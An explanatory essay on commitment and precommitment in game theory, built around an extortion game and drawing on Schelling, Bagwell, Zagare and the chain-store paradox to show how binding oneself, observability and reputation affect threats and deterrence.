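# Commitment, precommitment and self-modification against unscrupulous adversaries

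## What is a commitment, and how can having fewer options help?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." A negotiator who can no longer give way, and whose counterpart knows it, often gets better terms than one who still can. Game theory studies situations like this, in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In game theory, a commitment is a step that makes a later choice impossible, or gives it bad enough consequences that the person will not make it. A precommitment is a commitment that someone makes before an opponent moves, to influence either that move or one of their own later choices.

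One of Schelling's examples is a house sale. The buyer is willing to pay up to $20,000 and the seller knows it, so the seller doesn't believe him when he says he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would have left him $3,000 ahead, but with the forfeit it would leave him $2,000 behind, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling adds that the seller might be enraged enough to refuse out of spite, so the result also depends on the seller's motives.

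Giving up options would be pointless if nothing in the world responded to one's plans. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. An extra way of kicking the rock cannot hurt, because the rock does not respond to the kicker's plans and the kicker can ignore a bad option. A person can anticipate those plans, just as the seller would have anticipated the buyer's freedom to pay $19,000 and set his demand accordingly. The bet works by removing that freedom.

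The same edition includes the story of Cortez, who burned his ships after landing in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat and their best option was to fight. In this parable, the Aztecs saw the fire, concluded that so confident a commander must have good reasons, and withdrew, though the actual conquest was long and bloody. Burning the ships changed the soldiers' incentives and also led the enemy to draw a conclusion about facts it could not observe. Only the change of incentives is essential to commitment. The house seller has to lower his price even though he learns nothing new about the house or the buyer's finances.

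### Payoffs, threats and unscrupulous adversaries

A payoff is a number that stands for how much a player wants an outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. Game theorists usually assume that each player maximises expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of 10 or −4 has an expected utility of 3.

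Payoffs cover whatever a player cares about, which need not be the player's own comfort. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two saints who want only to feed starving children, one in Calcutta and the other in Bogotá. Each does better for her own city by nominating it for aid, whatever the other does, but together they raise less money than if they had cooperated.

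An unscrupulous adversary is an opponent who threatens, deceives or breaks promises whenever it expects to gain, and who responds only to consequences. It need not be cruel or mad, and its cause may even be good. It takes no pleasure in harm and does harm only when it expects to benefit. Telling it that its demand is unfair achieves nothing, because its payoffs already include everything it cares about, and fairness is not included. Telling it that the police will come can influence it, because that is new information about consequences. An opponent who would be ashamed to extort has different payoffs and is therefore playing a different game.

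The problem can arise even when nobody is sure of facing such an opponent. In Thomas Hobbes's argument for the state, as the older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, two ordinarily decent people can end up planning to attack each other merely because each thinks the other might cheat.

A threat is a declared intention to harm another if they do not comply, where carrying it out would also harm the threatener. Schelling distinguishes this from a report of one's incentives. A shop that announces it will match a rival's price cut, when it would do so anyway, is only giving information. The harm can be non-violent. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, analyse an extortioner who demands money from one player and threatens otherwise to reward another player for making the move that hurts the first. The extortioner would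 rather not pay that reward, so even this threat needs something to make it credible.

A threat, promise or refusal is credible when others have reason to expect that the person who made it will carry it out. A promise is a declared intention to do what someone else wants, and it needs something to make it credible whenever the person making it will later have a reason to break it. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, but only if the prisoner can bind himself not to inform on the kidnapper. Both would gain from this bargain, but they may find no way to make it.

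### The extortion game

Suppose an adversary can demand payment from a victim and threaten harm. The victim pays or refuses, and after a refusal the adversary either backs down or does the harm. Daniel Ellsberg described blackmail similarly in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a 1959 lecture: the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. The payoffs are as follows.

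| What happens | Victim | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the victim pays | −6 | 5 |
| Threat, the victim refuses, the adversary backs down | 0 | −1 |
| Threat, the victim refuses, the adversary does the harm | −10 | −3 |

The adversary loses 1 by making an empty threat, say in effort and exposure, and 2 more by doing the harm. These figures are illustrative. The results depend on the victim preferring to pay rather than suffer the harm, and on the adversary ranking payment first, then making no threat, then backing down, and doing the harm last. The harm also hurts the victim much more than the adversary, which the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists as a typical feature of extortion.

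A game tree shows such a situation as branching paths, with a fork at each decision and the payoffs at the ends. Game theorists solve it by backward induction. They work out the last mover's best choice, assume the last mover will make it, and then do the same for the decision before it.

If neither side is bound, the adversary makes the last choice after a refusal, and it backs down because −1 is better than −3. The victim can predict this, so it refuses and gets 0 instead of the −6 it would get by paying. The adversary can predict the refusal, so it makes no threat, since a threat would get it −1 and silence gets it 0. Both sides end with 0. An adversary that cares only about consequences is harmless here because everyone can see that it would not carry out its threat.

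Another pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its plan alone. The adversary plans to threaten and to do the harm if the victim refuses, and the victim plans to pay. The adversary already has its best outcome, and the victim, expecting harm after a refusal, prefers −6 to −10. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because the adversary would not do the harm if the victim actually refused.

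Commitment restores the threat. If the adversary binds itself to do the harm after a refusal, and the victim sees this before acting, the adversary can no longer back down. The victim must now choose between −6 for paying and −10 for refusing, so it pays. The adversary gets 5 instead of 0 and never has to do the harm. Schelling observed that with threats of this kind, the more certain the harm is to follow a refusal, the less likely it is to happen.

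The adversary's commitment has to be conditional on the victim refusing to pay. If the adversary bound itself to do the harm whatever the victim did, the victim would have no reason to pay. The adversary does not need to commit to sparing a victim who pays, because in this game harming that victim would only leave the adversary worse off. An unscrupulous adversary would have no reason to keep a promise never to make a second demand, but the game covers only a single demand and leaves that problem out.

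If the victim instead moves first, and visibly gives up the ability to pay before the adversary has bound itself to anything, a threat can no longer earn the adversary 5. It would earn −1 if the adversary planned to back down, or −3 if the adversary bound itself and then had to carry out the harm. Making no threat earns 0, so the adversary makes none, and the victim keeps the 6 that a bound adversary would have taken. The victim is no tougher than before and would still lose 10 if harmed. The result depends on the adversary counting only its own gains, since one that enjoyed the victim's suffering might do the harm anyway.

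If the adversary commits to harming and the victim commits to refusing, each unaware of the other's commitment, they get (−10, −3), the worst outcome in the table for both. Schelling describes the same accident between a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter in a society where an oath makes any offer final. Each swears to a price before the other's letter arrives. The buyer has offered less than the seller demands, so there is no sale, even though another price would have suited both.

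Timing matters as much to the victim as the commitment does. A victim who gives up the ability to pay after the adversary has bound itself turns a loss of 6 into a loss of 10. So does one who gave it up earlier and never let the adversary know. Schelling makes the point about stubbornness in general, that the time to display it is before the other side has committed itself, and that it does no good once a messenger arrives with the committed threat. (How to make a binding step visible and believable is a practical problem in its own right.)

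Backward induction implies that if neither side has bound itself, a rational adversary never makes a threat. Threats do occur in real life, so a victim who receives one knows that some assumption has failed. The adversary may have bound itself, made a mistake, or be bluffing. More generally, backward induction predicts how rational players would behave at points in the game that rational players would never reach, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the paradox of backward induction. A common fix, due to the economist Reinhard Selten, gives each player a small chance of doing something unintended, so that reaching such a point no longer contradicts the theory, but the victim still has to judge what kind of adversary made the threat.

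If the victim believes that refusing will bring the harm with probability *q*, refusing has an expected utility of −10*q*. Paying has a utility of −6, so a victim who maximises expected utility pays when *q* is above 0.6, even if they aren't certain the threat will be carried out.

Let *p* be the probability the adversary assigns to the victim paying. If the adversary has committed to carrying out the harm when the victim refuses, threatening is worth 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 3/8. If it is bluffing and will back down, threatening is worth 5*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/6. Bluffers are therefore harder to deter. The victim must make refusal look more than 5/6 likely to deter a bluffer, but only more than 5/8 likely to deter a committed adversary. However, a victim who refuses a bluffer loses nothing, because the bluffer doesn't carry out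 the harm.

The ability to bind oneself can also be a liability. Schelling gives a case in which one player would be safe from a threat if he could not make commitments. Because he can, the other player threatens him unless he commits in advance to the choice she wants. The secret ballot protects voters on the same principle. A voter who cannot prove how she voted cannot sell her vote, but nobody can effectively threaten her over it either.

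### Changing oneself, and binding oneself against oneself

Ramírez and colleagues distinguish two ways players can commit by altering their own side of a game. They can reduce their available strategies, as the victim does by giving up the ability to pay. Or they can change their own payoffs, for example by burning money or by handing the decision to an agent with different incentives. The house buyer's bet is a change of payoffs, because it leaves him able to pay $17,000 but unwilling to.

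All of these steps change outside circumstances. Self-modification means changing one's own dispositions (standing tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances), goals or way of deciding. In the extortion game, it can have the same effect as a contract. Suppose the adversary comes to place a value of 3 on taking revenge on anyone who refuses. Doing the harm is now worth 0 to it and backing down is still worth −1, so it would carry out the threat even though nothing outside it forces it to, and a victim who knows this pays.

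The victim can do the same. If it comes to loathe paying so much that payment counts as −12, it would rather suffer the harm than pay, and an adversary that knows this leaves it alone. Schelling ends his essay with a similar case, in which making one outcome worse for a player makes him immune to a threat and so leaves him better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a change of game, because people who escape a bad game by coming to care about different things have become different agents rather than found a cleverer way to play the old one.

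People can use precommitment to bind themselves against an opponent or against their own later temptation. Schelling worked on both, and *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) describes how he carried the strategy over from bargaining to what he called self-management. The classic case of self-control is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without steering for their rocks. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) gives a more everyday example. Schelling knows that at night he will want to watch the late movie, so he asks for a hotel room without a television, and would even pay extra for it. His preferences change between the afternoon and the night, and the room keeps him to the choice he made in the afternoon. Nobody else has to know about it. In the extortion game, a victim who gives up the ability to pay has the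 same preferences throughout, and would always rather lose 6 than 10. Giving up the option helps only by influencing the adversary, who has to see it done. If it works, the victim never reaches the point of wanting to pay, whereas Ulysses still hears the song and struggles to get free.

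## How does one make a binding move that an opponent will believe?

A victim in the extortion game is safe if it gives up the ability to pay and the adversary finds out in time. Outside the game, the victim has to find a way to give up an ability and prove that it has done so. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to bind themselves. They can try many methods, but most are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available.

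Some binding moves are unconditional. The house buyer's bet, for example, settles what he will do whatever the seller says. This works like moving first, because the opponent has to choose after one's own choice is fixed. According to the teaching notes *Strategic moves and commitment*, such a move must be irreversible, and the opponent must be able to observe it.

Because a threat is conditional, it can achieve things that moving first cannot. In one of Schelling's examples, a player called North wants to upset a status quo that suits East. East loses the status quo if he binds himself in advance to either of his two moves. To keep it, he has to bind himself to making the move that hurts them both if North goes ahead, and the other move if North holds back.

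The rule also needs clear terms. Once a threat has failed, both sides would prefer that the harm did not happen, so any vagueness gives the threatener an excuse not to carry it out. An opponent who sees the vagueness beforehand will discount the threat. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not yet fixed the basic allotments, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country's aid had been raised or cut, and the announcement was implausible from the start. Schelling advises attaching the penalty to something visible, even if it is unimportant in itself. To stop a man kicking a dog, one might threaten a small punishment for each step he takes towards it.

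A promise is also conditional, but the other side wants it kept and needs a way to enforce it. The legal "right" to be sued helps companies borrow money because lenders can enforce repayment in court. Where no court will enforce a promise, people have to find another way. A kidnapper's prisoner who promises not to talk could commit a crime in front of his captor, who could then expose him if he broke his promise. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does can pay in small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment.

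Threats often depend on promises. Schelling (1960) writes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat of massive destruction may deter enemies only if it also implies a promise to spare them if they comply.

All these moves have to come before the opponent's decision, and the opponent has to know about them. Schelling borrows the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law. Before a collision, one party may lose the power to prevent it while the other still can. Committing oneself means leaving the last clear chance to the opponent, in a way the opponent understands.

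### Devices for binding oneself

The most direct way is to destroy the means of retreat, as Cortez did with his ships. A government can similarly station a small force where it could not escape an attack, which makes full resistance more likely. Potential victims use the same method. Bank vaults have time locks, and some trucks carry signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and locks. A police officer whose tickets are numbered and cannot be erased may write down a car's licence number before speaking to the driver, who then gains nothing by threatening the officer.

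Such a device is just as binding when things go wrong. A robber who has not read the sign may attack a driver who cannot comply. The device also removes only one way of giving in, so an adversary may demand something else the victim can still hand over.

A forfeit owed to a third party leaves the option open but penalizes taking it. In the extortion game, a victim who would forfeit more than 4 by paying would rather suffer the harm, since a victim who paid would lose more than 10 in total. To make its own threat credible, an adversary needs a forfeit of more than 2 for backing down.

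Schelling points out that the house seller can get round the buyer's bet by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel it, and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party collects nothing. An extortioner can do the same with whoever holds the victim's bond. One remedy is to bet with so many people that negotiating with all of them would cost too much. Another is to use a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

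Delegation can bind someone in two ways. The agent may have instructions he cannot change, like a buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and will not meet again for months. Or the agent may have different incentives from the person he represents. An insurance company has more reason to carry out a threat to sue than a motorist settling his own claim, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling mentions proposals to make nuclear retaliation more credible by giving the weapons, and the responsibility for using them, to whichever allies were most resolute.

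Delegation fails if the principal can telephone the agent and change the instructions. An agent may also give way sooner than the principal would, because, as Schelling notes, some agents are rewarded more for reaching an agreement than for its terms. An adversary can also threaten or bribe the agent. Employers can make this harder by rotating watchmen or assigning them in random pairs, so that an outsider doesn't know whom to approach.

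A potential victim can also cut off communication. A racketeer cannot sell protection to someone who is never at home, and a kidnapper needs someone to receive the ransom demand. Schelling suggests that a law could require a kidnapped person's friends and relatives to be confined immediately, so that kidnappers would have nobody to bargain with, though he admits this may be impractical. Negotiators can get milder protection by restricting the agenda. If two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, and one side's representatives have no authority even to hear about other goods, the other side cannot easily threaten a punitive tariff on those goods.

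Being unreachable protects someone from threats only if the adversary knows they can't be reached. Otherwise the adversary may commit to a threat, send a demand that nobody receives, and then carry out the threat. Being unreachable also blocks offers that both sides would have accepted.

Automatic retaliation takes the decision away from the threatener. Schelling's example is a person who visibly carries explosives that would inevitably kill both him and any attacker. He may deter an attack better than someone who still controls his explosives, because nobody can hope that he will lose his nerve. A tripwire across an enemy's path works the same way if crossing it sets off the response.

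Nobody can stop an automatic device when it makes a mistake, either. Suppose an extortioner demands 6, and there is a probability *m* that the device harms a victim who has paid, who then loses another 10. The victim loses 6 + 10*m* on average by paying and 10 by refusing. When *m* is above 0.4, the victim does better by refusing, so a device this unreliable undermines the threat.

The last device leaves the outcome partly to chance. Some threats are so extreme that an opponent won't believe anyone would deliberately carry them out, but the opponent may still believe that the threatener will create a risk of the same disaster. A driver who speeds up on an icy road doesn't have to choose to crash, because he may be unable to stop even if he wants to. Schelling gave this kind of threat its own chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict*.

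In the extortion game, the adversary does not have to make the harm certain, because the victim pays once the risk of harm is above 0.6. At that level, the adversary loses 2.2 on average if the victim refuses, compared with 3 if the harm is certain. However, the adversary must not be able to control whether the harm happens. If it drew lots in private and drew the one for harm, it would still prefer to back down. Once the risk is real, the harm will sometimes happen even though neither side wanted it.

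### Chicken and the odds of failure

The game of Chicken is useful for working out how reliable a commitment device must be. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver who chooses the row.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

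The game has two Nash equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice. In both, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. If one driver visibly removes his steering wheel, the other gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so he swerves. Schelling mentions that a driver can also win by being the first to become fully and visibly insured, because he then has no reason to avoid an accident and no company will insure the other driver.

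If neither driver can bind himself, the game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each leaves the choice to chance. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability *s*. Swerving is worth −*s* on average, and going straight is worth (1 − *s*) − 10*s*, or 1 − 11*s*. The two are equal when *s* is 0.1. If both drivers go straight a tenth of the time, neither can gain by changing his plan, and each averages −0.1. They crash in one game in a hundred.

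Suppose the first driver removes his wheel, but the second fails to swerve with probability *e*. The second driver may not have noticed, may suspect a spare wheel under the seat, or may have thrown out his own wheel. The first driver gets 1 with probability 1 − *e* and −10 with probability *e*, which averages 1 − 11*e*. This is better than the mixed equilibrium's average of −0.1 only when *e* is below 0.1.

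The limit on the failure rate *e* depends on what would have happened without binding. If both drivers would have swerved, binding is worthwhile only when *e* is below 1/11, or about 0.09. If the driver who binds would have swerved alone and lost 1, the limit is 2/11, or about 0.18.

Whether binding is worthwhile depends even more on how much each side would lose in a collision. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) describes a game with the same structure as Chicken, in which two people can each claim an asset worth 99 and each lose 1 if they fight over it. In the mixed equilibrium, each claims it 99% of the time and expects 0. Someone bound to claim it would expect 99 − 100*e*, where *e* is the chance that the rival claims it anyway, so binding is worthwhile even if the rival ignores it 98 times out of 100. Myerson also shows that people can avoid the fight without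 any binding device if everyone already expects a particular person to claim the asset, because the other then does best to defer. He treats this shared expectation as a simple model of ownership.

A binding move can fail more often in the extortion game than in Chicken and still be worthwhile. Suppose adversaries always threaten a known payer, who therefore loses 6. A victim bound to refuse deters adversaries that know about the commitment and believe it. Let *q* be the probability that an adversary threatens anyway and does the harm. The bound victim expects to lose 10*q*, so it does better than the payer when *q* is below 0.6. This threshold is the same for a victim who has already received a threat, but the bound victim has to decide before any threat arrives.

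The limits differ because a bound driver risks 10 to gain about 1, while a bound victim risks 10 to save 6. A device that fails half the time would be disastrous in Chicken but still help the victim. The limit of 0.6 assumes that a known payer always receives a threat and that binding is free. If only half of known payers receive threats, paying costs 3 on average and *q* must be below 0.3. If known payers always receive threats but the device costs 1, *q* must be below 0.5.

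### Moving first when the opponent may not see

Economists call a player who commits first a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can gain by fixing its output before its rival does. A small example by the economist Kyle Bagwell shows both the advantage and how it can disappear. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through the example numerically. One can read the moves as levels of output. The leader's payoff is listed first.

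| | Follower produces little | Follower produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces the normal amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader produces the normal amount because that is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower does the same, and both get 4. If the leader can first bind itself to produce a lot, the follower's best reply is to produce little. The leader then gets 5 by committing to a move it would never have made in the simultaneous game.

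The leader can do better still by committing to odds. Suppose it binds itself to decide by tossing a coin weighted very slightly towards producing a lot, and the follower knows the odds but has to choose before seeing the result. Producing little is still slightly better for the follower, and the leader averages almost 5.5. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proved that a leader who can commit to odds does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by disobeying. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) extends the analysis to special cases in which payoffs coincide.

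The result covers only the leader's payoff, and the follower here gets about 2.5 instead of 4. It also assumes that the leader is bound and that the follower knows exactly what the leader is bound to. A commitment to odds is harder to check than a commitment to an action, because seeing a coin land once reveals very little about how it is weighted.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considered a follower who sees the leader's action slightly unreliably, for example through a report that is correct 99% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will produce a lot, it will treat any report to the contrary as an error and produce little anyway. The leader can then get 6 instead of 5 by producing the normal amount, since this won't change what the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it has no reason to be certain. The only equilibrium in which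 both sides make definite choices has both producing the normal amount and the follower ignoring the report. On this argument, even slight noise removes the advantage of moving first.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, that the argument depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. If reports are 99% accurate, the leader produces a lot 99% of the time. A report that it produced the normal amount is then equally likely to be a correct report of a rare choice or a false report of the usual one. After such a report, the follower is indifferent between producing little, which it does about 49% of the time, and producing the normal amount, which it does just often enough to remove the leader's gain from cheating. The leader averages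 about 4.99, hardly less than with perfect observation.

Turocy finds that this equilibrium persists until the report is only 75% accurate, at which point the leader still averages 4.5. However, the game with 99% accuracy has a third equilibrium, in which the leader produces a lot only 1% of the time and averages about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one that favours the leader, but a player who expected one of the others would have no reason to depart from it.

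The same problem arises when the follower must give up a small part of its payoff to observe the leader. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games the result is then the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. A follower that is sure what it will see has no reason to look, so the leader has no reason to make a choice that helps only if it is seen. The leader's advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can choose how much to spend on a more precise signal. For games with several leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that a little noise can eliminate some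 outcomes of the noiseless game, but at least one approximately survives except in special cases.

In the extortion game, the unravelling starts only if the victim finds it costly to bind itself. A victim whom the adversary leaves alone gets 0 whether it is bound or not, so it gains nothing by secretly staying free. But if the device costs even 0.1, a victim who is certain of being left alone will save the money. The adversary can foresee this, so it cannot be sure that all victims are bound. Evidence that is cheap to check and hard to fake matters most when the device is expensive. (Computer programs that can read each other's code come close to perfect observation.)

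Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They used a game much like his, with payoffs of up to 6.40 German marks a round. Three groups of 40 students played five rounds, each with a different partner. In one group, the second mover saw the first mover's actual choice. In the other two, the second mover saw a report of that choice, which was correct 99% of the time in one group and 90% in the other. The first movers drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether the report would be true, and everyone knew the odds.

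With perfect observation, 15 of the 20 first movers made the Stackelberg choice in the first round and 14 did in the last. With 1% noise, the number rose from 13 to 19, contrary to Bagwell's prediction. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Huck and Müller then ran ten rounds with 22 new students and 10% noise, and the number rose from 3 of 11 first movers to 9 of 11.

The second movers mostly treated the report as if it were the action. In the noisy games they received 212 reports of the Stackelberg choice and replied to only 16 of them as though they were false. First movers learned that their choices influenced the reply and took advantage of this. Huck and Müller suspect that the results with perfect observation were weaker because some of the students got bored.

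The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a little noise makes commitment worthless once people have had some practice. But when the noise was high enough to notice, most first movers gave up their advantage at first and needed several rounds to learn not to. A victim of extortion may get no practice rounds, and a real adversary seldom knows how reliable its information is.

### Should credibility rest on binding at all?

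Some deterrence theorists think this whole approach is wrong about where credibility comes from. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* summarises a theory that he and Kilgour published in 2000, in which a threat is credible only if the threatener would prefer to carry it out when the time came. He applies Selten's requirement that players choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach. He accuses earlier theorists of assuming that governments are rational when being deterred but irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

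One of Zagare's models has the same structure as the extortion game. A challenger can make a demand, a defender can concede or resist, and the challenger can then back down or fight. If the challenger would rather back down than fight, it makes no demand, just as an unbound extortioner makes no threat. Deterrence then succeeds even though the defender's threat to fight is not credible, because the defender would rather concede than fight. If only the challenger's preference changes, and it would rather fight than back down, the defender concedes and deterrence fails. Zagare concludes that the challenger's preferences can matter more than the defender's, and that theorists have focused too much on the defender.

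Zagare sees no support in the historical record for tactics such as removing the steering wheel. He cites Danilovic's 2002 study of extended deterrence, in which a state tries to protect an ally by threatening potential attackers. Danilovic found that a state's interests in the region predicted the outcome far better than its use of coercive bargaining tactics. In a 1988 statistical study, Huth found that firm but flexible negotiation was associated with success. Zagare therefore recommends offering to cooperate if the other side does, and argues that an unconditional hard line generally fails.

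Part of this dispute is about words. Someone who has destroyed the means of retreat has no choice left to make, so keeping the commitment cannot later become irrational. A large enough forfeit changes what the person prefers, which is what Zagare asks for. His objection does succeed against a threatener who only announces that he is bound, or who could reverse the step when it mattered. Schelling would not have disagreed, since he thought a threatener had to rearrange or display his incentives so that he would have a reason to carry out the threat.

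The remaining disagreement is about how often people can bind themselves. The evidence on states suggests that they seldom manage it in a crisis, or that it seldom makes much difference when they do. That evidence may not apply to a shop with a time-locked safe, because a shop can bind itself more simply than a government can. States also usually want something from each other after the crisis, which gives them a reason to stay flexible, whereas a shopkeeper just wants the robber to leave them alone.

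Zagare's emphasis on preferences also suggests a defence that needs no binding device. A deterrent threat works only if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than if that side had left things as they were. An extortioner's threat has to be worse for the victim than paying. If the victim in the extortion game can reduce the harm from 10 to anything below 6, it will prefer to refuse even when the harm is certain. An adversary that knows the victim has done this has nothing to gain from a threat.

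## Can a reputation for refusing replace a binding device?

A victim who expects many threats may have a reason to refuse even without a time lock or a forfeit. Suppose a series of adversaries can each make a demand in the extortion game, and each has bound itself to do the harm if the victim refuses. A threatened victim loses 6 by paying and 10 by refusing, so the victim loses an extra 4 by refusing. If even one later adversary makes no threat because of that refusal, the victim saves 6. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms often reason like this, but game theorists found this reasoning hard to justify.

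### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten set out the difficulty in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974). A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, and each knows everything that has happened so far. If a competitor enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) gives the payoffs for each town.

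| What happens in the town | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The competitor enters and the chain shares | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the chain fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain is in the same position as the victim facing a series of bound adversaries. Entering a town corresponds to making a threat, sharing to paying, and fighting to refusing.

Fighting early looks sensible. In *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, Trockel (1986) imagines that the chain fights the first seven entrants and the next nine competitors stay out. The chain earns nothing in the first seven markets but 45 in the next nine, already more than the 40 it would earn by sharing all 20.

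Backward induction leads to the opposite conclusion. In the last town, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it shares and gets 2 rather than 0. The last competitor can predict this and enters, whatever the chain did before. In the 19th town, fighting would reduce the chain's payoff by 2 and could not keep the last competitor out, so the chain shares there too, and the 19th competitor enters. The same argument applies to the 18th town and so on back to the first. All 20 competitors enter and the chain never fights.

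Selten's paradox is the conflict between this conclusion and how people would plausibly behave. Selten did not dispute the induction, but he thought that explaining real behaviour would need a theory of limited rationality. Trockel describes the problem from the point of view of the eighth competitor, which has a proof that the chain will share but has just watched it fight seven times. The competitor could trust the proof and enter, but it might reasonably give more weight to what it has seen.

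Rosenthal answers that nobody should treat another person's future choice as certain. The last competitor may think the chain will probably share, but any doubt makes entering less attractive. If people are more likely to pick the worse of two options when the difference is small, doubts about the last town produce larger doubts about the town before it. Rosenthal only sketches how the argument applies to the chain store, but he expects the doubts to grow until most of the early competitors stay out.

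### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, keep the players fully rational but have the competitors believe there is a small probability that the chain prefers fighting to sharing. The extortion game with bound adversaries is a special case of their model, so its payoffs can illustrate the model.

Suppose a victim is either ordinary or stubborn. An ordinary victim would rather pay than suffer the harm, while a stubborn one would rather suffer the harm and always refuses. Adversaries cannot tell the two apart, but they know the probability *p* that the victim is stubborn.

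If there is only one adversary, an ordinary victim pays and only a stubborn one refuses. The chance of a refusal is therefore *p*, the probability that the victim is stubborn, and a bound adversary makes the threat unless *p* is above 5/8.

Now suppose two adversaries come one after the other, and *p* is 0.4. If an ordinary victim pays the first, the second knows the victim is ordinary and makes a threat too, so the victim loses 12 in total. If the victim refuses the first, it loses 10 and then either nothing or another 6. Refusing is worthwhile only if it stops the second adversary at least two-thirds of the time.

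Ordinary victims cannot always refuse in equilibrium. If they did, the second adversary would learn nothing from a refusal, leave *p* at 0.4 and make its threat anyway. They cannot always pay either, because the second adversary would then take any refusal as proof that the victim was stubborn, and an ordinary victim could protect itself by refusing once.

In the solution, an ordinary victim refuses the first threat with probability 0.4. By Bayes' rule, a victim who refused is then stubborn with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 5/8. This makes the second adversary indifferent between threatening and staying silent. It stays silent two-thirds of the time, which makes the ordinary victim indifferent between paying and refusing.

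The first adversary would therefore meet a refusal with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.64. This is just above 5/8, so the adversary makes no threat. The second adversary has learned nothing about the victim, so it makes a threat, and an ordinary victim pays. The victim loses 6 instead of 12, even though a 40% chance of stubbornness would not have deterred a lone adversary.

Each additional adversary multiplies the probability of a stubborn victim needed to deter the first threat by 5/8. This probability is about 0.39 with two adversaries, 0.24 with three, and just under 0.1 with five. If there are 20 adversaries and one victim in ten is stubborn, the first 16 make no threat. An ordinary victim then expects to lose 24, instead of the 120 it would lose by paying all of them. If only one victim in a thousand is stubborn, adversaries still make no threats while at least 15 encounters remain.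 With slightly different payoffs, Kreps and Wilson find that the same chance is enough when more than ten encounters remain.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar result in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. In Trockel's simplified version of their model, the competitors think the chain may have no option except to fight. The equivalent in the extortion game is a victim who cannot pay. A few shops with time-locked safes can therefore protect many without them, as long as robbers can't tell which are which. A victim can have a reputation for refusing without having a binding device, but only if adversaries think that this victim might be bound or might have unusual motives.

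Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that a reputation for refusing can work even when every adversary knows the victim is ordinary, provided that each is unsure whether the others know it. Each then expects the victim to refuse in order to impress the others. Selten's argument requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the victim is ordinary, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Kreps and Wilson consider this a very strong assumption about real life.

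A single payment destroys this kind of reputation. A stubborn victim never pays, so paying once shows that the victim is ordinary, and every later adversary makes a threat. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they built this fragility into the model and that it is part of what makes the reputation valuable. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by assuming the right small doubt, and we can't learn from game theory which doubts people actually have.

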